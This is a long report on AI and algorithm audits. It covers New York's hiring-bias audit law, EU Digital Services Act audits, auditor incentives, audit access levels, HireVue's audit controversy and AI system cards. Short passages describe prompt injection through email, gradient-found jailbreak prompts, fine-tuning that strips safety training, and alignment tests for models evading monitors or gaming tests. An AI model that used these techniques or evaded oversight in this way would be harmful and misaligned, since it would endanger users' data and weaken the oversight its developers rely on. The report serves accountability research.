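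A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially" assist hiring decisions. It may also be waiting for an auditor, or have chosen not to post its audit. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. They could count the employers that had complied, but couldn't tell how many were required to. Their sample also leans towards professional jobs, so it may not represent companies that hire shop or warehouse staff.

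The audits that employers did post looked good. Wright and colleagues found 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of them below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, later took it down, and did not answer the researchers' questions.

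In the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the better-looking results that Wright and colleagues found, because their reports contained about 30 ratios each and a single low one puts an audit in the 53%. The low ratios in the later collection all came from breakdowns by race, or by race and sex together, which most model cards leave out. None came from comparing men with women overall.

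An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it. One violation lasting all year would cost at most $547,500 in fines, and Wright and colleagues argue that a federal or private discrimination case could cost far more. However, the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, was for $365,000, less than that maximum. The size of the city's fine therefore probably matters less than the chance that the city will notice the violation.

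### How closely the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. It also reports that DCWP had looked at the audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

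Timko and Schmidt describe the missed cases in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The cases involved the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the employer posted the results. DCWP used neither its workbook for such reviews nor the help available from the city's technology office.

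The 17 are potential violations, and more than one may belong to the same company. But the comparison may understate what the city missed, because the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, which left out every employer that had posted nothing.

The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the agency no such power. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It would not commit to looking for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigating the cases the Comptroller had found.

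DCWP has since gained staff, money and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. This is a forecast, and the larger agency may still put other work first. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, which could lead to tougher rules, but the law itself doesn't set a minimum ratio.

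### What auditors saw inside companies

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or knew the system well, between July 2023 and January 2024. Many of the interviewees' difficulties arose because the law makes employers responsible for the audits, but vendors often hold the data. Confidentiality agreements sometimes blocked access, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". The paper also describes a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country is. Other auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this.

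*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of a client's data that gave the best results.

In the interviews, auditors also described how clients reacted to bad results. One compared the reaction to the stages of grief. Clients first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the finding. Another said some clients shared little data until the first results showed a problem, and then gave full access. An auditor also said the law had prompted clients to think about responsible AI and to describe their system in a single document for staff.

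These accounts suggest that some companies learned something new from their audits, which is the simplest way for an audit to lead to a better product. But the interviewees sell audits and related advice, so they have an interest in believing their work has an effect. The law does not require employers or vendors to fix anything, and the study did not track whether vendors changed their tools.

### Signs that New York employers changed their tools

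The clearest change on record comes from one employer that answered Wright and colleagues' email. It said that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York City. This changed the employer's conduct but did not improve the tool, and applicants in the city may now face human recruiters who are either more biased or less biased than the tool. The employer that took down its audit may also have stopped using its tool, or it may only have hidden the result.

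The law requires an audit every year, but it is hard to tell from the repeat audits whether the tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. The other 12 employers or vendors may have stopped using their tools, missed the deadline or posted the new report somewhere hard to find. The 13 pairs were hard to compare because some of the second reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the first, others used newer data, and the reports often lacked a version number that would show whether the vendor had changed the software. A better ratio in 2024 could therefore come from a better tool or from different applicants. Some employers also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved the earlier figures still had them.

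The Ada Lovelace Institute, which took part in the interview study, concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a strong audit system that made hiring fairer. But Wright and colleagues could not tell whether discrimination in hiring had fallen, risen or become harder to detect, because so few audits were public.

### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

Companies have less say over whether the EU's law applies to them. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It named the first 19 in April 2023, and the first audit period ran from August 2023 to August 2024, according to Holistic AI's *The conclusion of the first independent DSA audit period*. The 19 included Facebook, TikTok, Amazon's shop, Google Search and Wikipedia.

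Article 37 of the DSA requires each provider to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. Many concern procedures, such as how users can report illegal posts and what a platform publishes about its moderation. Others concern algorithms. For example, a platform must explain the main factors its recommender system uses to choose what people see, and may not use profiles of children to target advertisements at them. Articles 34 and 35 also require providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and children.

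The auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one, and can issue a disclaimer if it can't reach a conclusion. It judges each obligation separately, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains.

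The provider then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but must give reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem. IEU Monitoring reproduces Commission guidance on publishing these reports along with the audits and risk assessments. The audit also goes to the Commission, which can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual turnover for breaking the law. Grant Thornton cites that figure to advertise its services in *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*.

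### Two rounds of platform audits

The first reports came out in late 2024, and 18 of the 19 platforms received a negative opinion overall, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Wikipedia was the exception. The second round followed in November and December 2025, with reports for all the designated services except the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* records. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared the two rounds:

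| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These percentages must describe individual obligations, since nearly every platform received a negative overall opinion in the first round. A small share of failures can produce that result. If a platform had 50 obligations and an independent 11% chance of failing each one, its chance of passing them all would be about 0.3%. At 6%, it would still be below 5%. Real failures probably cluster, because a company with poor records tends to fail several obligations at once. But the calculation shows why the overall opinion is a poor guide to progress.

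The drop from 11% to 6% may mean that platforms fixed what the auditors had found. It could also reflect newly designated platforms, more lenient auditors, or obligations on which the auditors gave no opinion because the Commission was investigating. There is also no comparison group, because the law covers every platform of this size. A firmer test would follow one failed obligation through the auditor's recommendation, the platform's written response and the next auditor's conclusion. The DSA makes this possible by requiring platforms to publish each document, whereas in New York the earlier audit may no longer be on the employer's website.

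Some problems persisted in the second round. Obligations on content moderation drew more negative opinions than any others. KPMG found that platforms also continued to struggle with their terms and conditions, their systems for reporting illegal content and their transparency reports.

In the first round of audits, X was the only provider to receive any negative opinions on systemic risk, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The auditors had checked whether platforms documented a process for assessing risks, whether they linked each risk to a remedy, and whether the paperwork broadly matched the law. A platform could pass all three checks while its recommender system kept showing harmful videos to teenagers. DSA Observatory also found that some of the benchmarks for compliance came from the platforms themselves.

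Auditors issued four disclaimers on systemic risk, all for providers that the Commission was already investigating over those duties. Leaving the question to the regulator avoids prejudging its case, but it also means that the auditors reached no conclusion where there was most reason to suspect a breach. According to the preamble to the EU's audit rules, which Lexaris reproduces, auditors are expected to assess compliance "early on" and so help regulators supervise, but in these four cases the Commission began investigating before the auditors reported. The Commission also opened the case that led to its €120 million fine on X in December 2025, for breaking other parts of the DSA, in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared.

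The algorithms themselves have received less study. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how selected audit reports dealt with the profiling of minors, recommender systems and advertisements based on sensitive data. After two rounds of audits, they wrote that little was still known about how auditors work or how well audits ensure compliance.

### Coverage, tests and consequences compared

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
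|---|---|---|
| Who decides coverage | The employer, by judging how much its tool counts | The Commission, by number of users |
| What the auditor tests | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Compliance with a long list of obligations, many of them procedural |
| Pass mark | None | The legal obligation, sometimes with the platform's own benchmark |
| After a bad result | The employer posts it and may carry on | Recommendations, a written response within a month and a possible fine |
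| Where results appear | On each employer's website | In public reports that also go to the Commission |

The rule on who must be audited has the biggest effect on what outsiders can learn. Anyone could see that Temu and XNXX were missing from the second round of EU reports, but nobody can list which employers are missing in New York. The city could come closer to such a list by requiring an audit for any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the score, as Wright and colleagues recommend.

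New York's test is better in one respect, because an impact ratio, though flawed, measures what happened to people. A DSA auditor can approve a risk assessment without measuring whether harm to users fell. The EU has stronger follow-up, because a platform must respond to the auditor in writing and the regulator can check whether it did what it promised.

The audited companies also differ in how easily they can fix problems. A platform usually built the software it runs, so it can change a recommender system that fails an audit. A New York employer usually rents its hiring tool, so if the ratio is bad, it has to persuade the vendor to change the software or find another vendor. Local Law 144 places no duties on the vendor.

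## Why an auditor's pay and access affect the findings

New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act both let the company under audit choose and pay its auditor. Financial accountants, factory inspectors and pollution auditors have long worked under the same arrangement, and economists have measured how it affects their reports. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, argued that people drafting AI policy had neglected this evidence. They compared American audit schemes in areas ranging from nursing homes to children's toys by who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, what qualifications it needs and what happens after it reports.

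Every scheme Raji and colleagues examined gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outsiders studying AI products often lacked. Wherever the audited company chose and paid the auditor, the auditor also needed accreditation, and AI auditing had no established equivalent. They concluded that an audit may be no different in practice from an internal review if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what it can examine, and has to do little afterwards. Their survey of the research is selective, as they acknowledge, and most of the studies it cites are not experiments, though an important one from India is.

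### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors could hardly have been taking all the required measurements.

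Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers gave each plant a randomly chosen auditor, which it could not replace.
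- **Central payment:** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

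Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The researchers' estimates for all pollutants give roughly these results:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

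The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, readings for dust and soot were especially suspicious. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but back-checks found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Someone inventing a figure might well choose one just under the limit, since a very low one could attract attention.

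In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The new rules therefore did more than attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own measurements of the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

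Pollution could fall without much more compliance because the dirtiest plants cut back the most, often without reaching the limit. They also faced the greatest risk of punishment if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

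The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because the plants under the new rules got all four. Testing each one separately would have needed many more plants. Two results suggest that accuracy pay and back-checks may have mattered. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules.

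The changes tested in the experiment probably depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work. With back-checks alone, an auditor would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. Raji and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about who pays the auditor, but its design can't isolate that effect. A government that copied only the central pool might see little improvement.

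AI audits are harder to check than the pollution audits in Gujarat, where the legal limit was a number and a second team could measure the same chimney. But New York City could check its hiring audits by recalculating a random sample of the impact ratios from the original data. The State Comptroller's review found that the city had missed many potential violations, which suggests this would be worthwhile. Better reports would not necessarily lead to better hiring tools, though, because New York's law sets no minimum ratio, whereas Gujarat's regulator punished plants for serious breaches.

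### What a clean report is worth

The value of a clean report depends on how many breaches the auditor would have caught. If compliant firms always pass, the chance that a firm with a clean report is in breach is:

Chance of breach = b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms (20%) are in breach. Auditors who catch 90% of breaches miss 20 of those firms and issue 820 clean reports, so a firm with a clean report has a 2.4% chance of being in breach. Auditors who catch 30% miss 140 and issue 940 clean reports, which raises the chance to 14.9%. With no audit the chance would be 20%, so a clean report from the second group is only slightly better than no audit.

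Those two catch rates are realistic. Assuming Gujarat's auditors never reported a compliant reading as a breach, the table above implies that they caught about 35% of excessive readings under the old rules and 86% under the new ones. About a third of the readings they reported as compliant were actually excessive under the old rules, and about one in twelve under the new ones.

The figures get worse when firms can choose their auditors. Suppose half the auditors catch 90% of breaches and the other half catch 30%. The 800 compliant firms split evenly between them, but all 200 firms in breach go to the lenient auditors. Those auditors then issue 540 clean reports, 140 of them (25.9%) to firms in breach. A firm with a clean report from a lenient auditor is therefore more likely to be in breach than a firm picked at random (20%). Most readers don't know which auditors are lenient, which is one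 reason Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, grades that show how far an auditor relied on the company's word.

### Repeat business, from factories to Enron

Raji and colleagues cite evidence of this kind of shopping from car-emissions tests. Owners were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car, and stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the emissions standard.

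An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which Raji and colleagues also cite, found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before, and that better-trained teams found more violations. Because the analysis relied on existing audit records, it is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat lottery.

The evidence is mixed on whether making companies change auditors regularly helps, because auditors also learn from experience with a client. An auditor might need a long time to understand how a large platform handles the data behind its housing advertisements. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of effort.

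After the Enron scandal, the United States reformed auditing but left companies paying their own auditors. Enron, an energy company, had bought both auditing and consulting from Arthur Andersen. Many people think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to the reckless accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, required accounting firms to rotate the partner leading each audit, and created a board to oversee the firms. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to rotate audit firms as well, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

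Companies still choose and pay their auditors and can fire them, an arrangement that Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie* criticizes. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank. While KPMG was finishing its audit of the bank, the bank was debating whether to replace it. The bank's chief executive urged KPMG to sponsor a cycling team that the bank supported, and KPMG said it would consider doing so. The bank collapsed barely a month later. The exchange does not prove that KPMG softened its audit, but it shows the pressure an auditor can be under.

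The oversight board seems to have helped. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to its inspections did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, who typically audited foreign companies. Like Gujarat's back-checks, the inspections check the auditor's own work, and they seem to help even when the client still pays. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for frontier AI. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to AI companies, staff to wait before moving between the two, and researchers to explore other ways of paying for audits.

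### What each level of access can establish

Even an honest auditor will miss faults that the company keeps out of sight. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access, which auditors can combine:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | That a particular failure exists |
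| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The same, with a more efficient search |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal calculations and the ability to retrain it | Failures that ordinary questions rarely trigger, and abilities that safety training has hidden |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Where a fault came from and what the developer did about it |

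A black-box auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding one example, but showing that there are none is much harder. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen requests and gets no dangerous answers. At 95% confidence, the failure rate for such requests could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 dangerous answers per million. That limit does not apply to requests unlike those in the sample, such as jailbreaks, which people write to get round a model's safeguards. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

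With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for prompts that make the model fail. Some of these prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. Researchers have found that this can undo almost all of a model's safety training, which matters if customers can retrain the model or a thief could steal it.

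Inspecting a model's internal calculations can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter conservative and liberal users by agreeing with their politics. If an auditor questions the chatbot and finds no flattery, that shows only that those particular answers look fine. If no classifier could identify a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the answers do not depend on the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for doing this are imperfect, and a failed search may mean that the auditor used the wrong classifier.

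Outside-the-box access is the most useful for judging a developer's conduct, because it covers things an auditor can't see in the product's answers. An internal test report can show that the developer knew about a fault, and later records can show whether it retrained the model, added a filter or released the product anyway.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests show how the actual product behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than tests that need deeper access. Gender Shades and the early studies of Facebook's advertising used only black-box access and found serious problems. Black-box auditors can also borrow from white-box methods. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an open model.

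The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Black-box access is often enough to show that a system has faults, but auditors need deeper access to support a clean report. Casper and colleagues base their case on technical research and do not estimate how many more faults auditors would find in practice with deeper access. Their argument therefore gives no basis for raising the catch rate in the formula above from, say, 30% to 90%.

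### Secrecy, security and on-site review

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A rival could profit from leaked code or training methods, and leaked weights would let anyone run a dangerous model without the company's safeguards. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that testing inputs and outputs would always verify a system's performance better than looking at source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They point out that companies also have less legitimate reasons for secrecy, because deeper audits could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

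They propose three ways to reduce the risk of leaks:

- **Remote tools:** A developer could let auditors run calculations on a model without copying its weights. Auditors could first build their tests on a mock version, then submit them to run on the real one.
- **Secure rooms:** Auditors could work at the developer's premises, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.
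- **Legal duties:** Contracts and professional rules could penalise auditors who reveal secrets, as they do in financial auditing.

Remote access still carries a risk, because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to particular requests and having someone else settle the dispute. They argue that these measures could reduce the risk to roughly the level a company already accepts from its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to share even with an auditor on site.

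On-site review can still fail if the company controls what happens during the visit. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The firm missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. They also cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods. An AI company that knows the date of a visit could also change its behavior for it, so the auditor needs to choose some of the records, staff and test times itself.

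### HireVue and audit-washing

HireVue sells software that scores job interviews recorded on a webcam. In 2019, AI researchers called its analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil". The company sought outside evaluations partly to build trust, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). It hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm, which interviewed HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing job seekers, and reviewed company documents. In 2021, critics accused HireVue of audit-washing, or making a narrow audit look like a broad endorsement.

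ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit covered only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers and left out those that HireVue customises for clients. ORCAA stated that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use it examined was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. ORCAA also took HireVue's word for which repairs the company had made.

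*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that anyone who wanted to read ORCAA's audit of HireVue had to accept a non-disclosure agreement. The policy researcher Alex Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, which its chief executive, Kevin Parker, disputed in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. In The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), HireVue defended the audit by saying that it had worked with ORCAA to choose "a representative use case". That is hard to reconcile with ORCAA's own caveat. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI for bias, complained that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral".

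The episode also shows how publicity can credit an audit with changes it did not cause. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) put the two events in one headline, but ORCAA recorded that HireVue had begun phasing out facial analysis before the audit. Parker told VentureBeat that the decision followed bad press and an internal study that found the feature's benefit did not justify the concern it caused.

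The audit seems to have led to a smaller change. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little material. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue responded by letting the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap, although ORCAA did not check this independently. The change may not have helped candidates, since an algorithm is not obviously better than a person at judging a short answer such as "I don't know".

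A rival hiring company, pymetrics, gave its auditors better access but faced a similar dispute over their independence. Academics examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data, then published their methods and results. But the company funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. Other researchers criticised pymetrics in an open letter for marketing the study as a third-party audit.

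### What auditors said they wanted

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini also asked people in the field what would make audits more effective. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey replies. Only 56 of those who replied had taken part in an AI audit, and 11 said they had done so as third parties. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of AI Now, told them that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

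Digital Government Hub's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a summary of the study, reports broad agreement on compulsory independent audits, publication of the results, and telling people when an algorithm is making decisions about them. The researchers themselves also recommended that audits take account of reported real-world harm and involve the people most at risk, and that there be a formal system for evaluating auditors, perhaps with accreditation.

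Auditors stand to gain from compulsory audits, so their support is weak evidence that such audits work. Their support for publishing audit results is more telling, because publication would expose their own work to criticism. However, the auditors surveyed may not represent the whole profession, and the survey took place before New York's law or the Digital Services Act had produced any audits.

### Researchers who audit without an invitation

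A researcher who tests a product uninvited has no client to please, but usually has only black-box access and may face legal threats. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed its critics. A company can also block a study without going to court, for example by forbidding automated data collection in its terms of service.

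In the United States, outside researchers have mainly worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and a year later the Justice Department told prosecutors not to use it against good-faith security research. That policy helps people who look for security flaws more than those who test for bias, and it does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms, but this rule does not cover AI models that companies sell directly to businesses.

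Many researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a promise in law or from a company not to punish people who follow stated rules. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that policymakers and developers create targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. These safe harbours would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and would be designed to avoid leaving nobody liable for harm.

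Those conditions are reasonable, but somebody has to decide who qualifies for access. Raji and colleagues object to reserving it for academics, who may choose questions for their novelty rather than their importance to the people affected. They would let journalists, law firms and public-interest groups earn certification too, and would withdraw certification from anyone who sold a company's secrets to a competitor or failed to protect its data.

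## System cards: from product explanations to release reports, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who test a product without the developer's invitation see only the version that customers get. They usually learn about earlier versions, internal tests and the decision to release from a system card, the developer's own record of the whole product. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish one with each major model.

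### One model, several products

A model card could describe the smile detector of 2018 fairly well, because the model did one job and was more or less the whole product. A chatbot's model does many jobs and is only part of the product. On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model as two products (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. A record of the model alone could not show which requests each product refuses.

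It would also leave out the tools. A chatbot that only writes text can give bad advice. If the developer connects it to a user's email, a stranger can send a message with hidden instructions that trick the chatbot into forwarding private files. Developers call this prompt injection, and the danger depends on what the product is allowed to do as much as on the model.

### Meta's explanations and OpenAI's release reports

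The name "system card" has been used for two different kinds of document. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced the first kind in February of that year to help ordinary users understand how AI shapes what they see. The pilot explained how Instagram ranks posts in a feed. According to Meta (2022), Instagram's Equity team had already written model cards, but the people it consulted stressed what happens to a model's output afterwards. Another model may use the output, or the company may base a policy decision on it. Meta later published 22 of these cards to explain products already in use, including 14 for Facebook features such as Reels and Marketplace.

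In *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022), Furkan Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris proposed a stricter kind of system card, a scorecard for the results of a formal audit. Its 56 criteria form a grid that covers the data, model, code and system at each stage from development to assurance. Such a card would report an auditor's conclusions, whereas the cards that AI companies adopted report the developer's own.

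OpenAI published its first system card in April 2022 for DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company described risks such as sexual images and stereotyped pictures of people in different jobs, along with its filters and its decision to start with a small group of users. More than 50 outside experts helped test GPT-4, and in that model's card, published in March 2023, OpenAI printed answers from an early version beside answers from the released version. The early version offered ideas when asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, while the released version refused.

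That comparison shows that the model changed between the first tests and the launch, but not what OpenAI would have released had it not planned to publish a card. Nearly all the later evidence has the same limitation.

### What a card contains in late 2026

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card to fit on one or two pages. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the sections on alignment and monitoring alone fill pages 20 to 70. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer and users intend, such as whether it obeys a restriction when breaking it would make the task easier. Monitoring tests check whether another program can spot misconduct by reading the model's written reasoning.

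Anthropic's cards cover similar topics in a different order. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, and on *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Anthropic's card.

| Part of the card | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Biology, autonomous action, cybersecurity |
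| Safeguards | Refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, security controls | Refusals, resistance to prompt injection |
| Alignment | Concealed obstacles, signs that the model recognises a test, evasion of monitors | An update on the risk from misaligned behaviour |
| Outside testers | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), among others | METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do |
| Release decision | Which risk thresholds the models meet, and the safeguards applied | One model released with two levels of safeguards |
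| Less usual contents | Protection against rivals who copy a model by training on its answers | An assessment of the model's own welfare |

Each company bases its release decisions on a policy it wrote itself. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires.

Google has kept the older name, "model card", and splits the material differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to give "essential information" on the model's limitations, safety performance and mitigations. According to its safety page, Google DeepMind puts the full results of its tests for severe risks in separate safety reports and summarises them in the model cards. In the report on Gemini 3 Pro, it conceded that its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological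 and nuclear misuse were highly uncertain because so little historical data exists.

### A biology rating, from threshold to release

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares cards from four companies, suggests that an outsider should be able to follow a card from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to a safeguard, and then to some account of the remaining risk. If one of these steps is missing, the company may still be candid, but the card gives readers only a summary of its judgement.

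OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology under its Preparedness Framework, and an outside group tested the same model. The framework has two levels. In the version published in 2025, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if, for example, it could help an expert create a dangerous new one.

The outside group was SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the model, including one with no biological safeguards.

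| Step | What OpenAI published | What outsiders found | What a reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Definitions of High and Critical | Anyone can read and criticise them | That OpenAI drew the lines in the right places |
| Test | Separate sets of tests for High and for Critical | SecureBio ran its own | That such tests reveal real-world danger |
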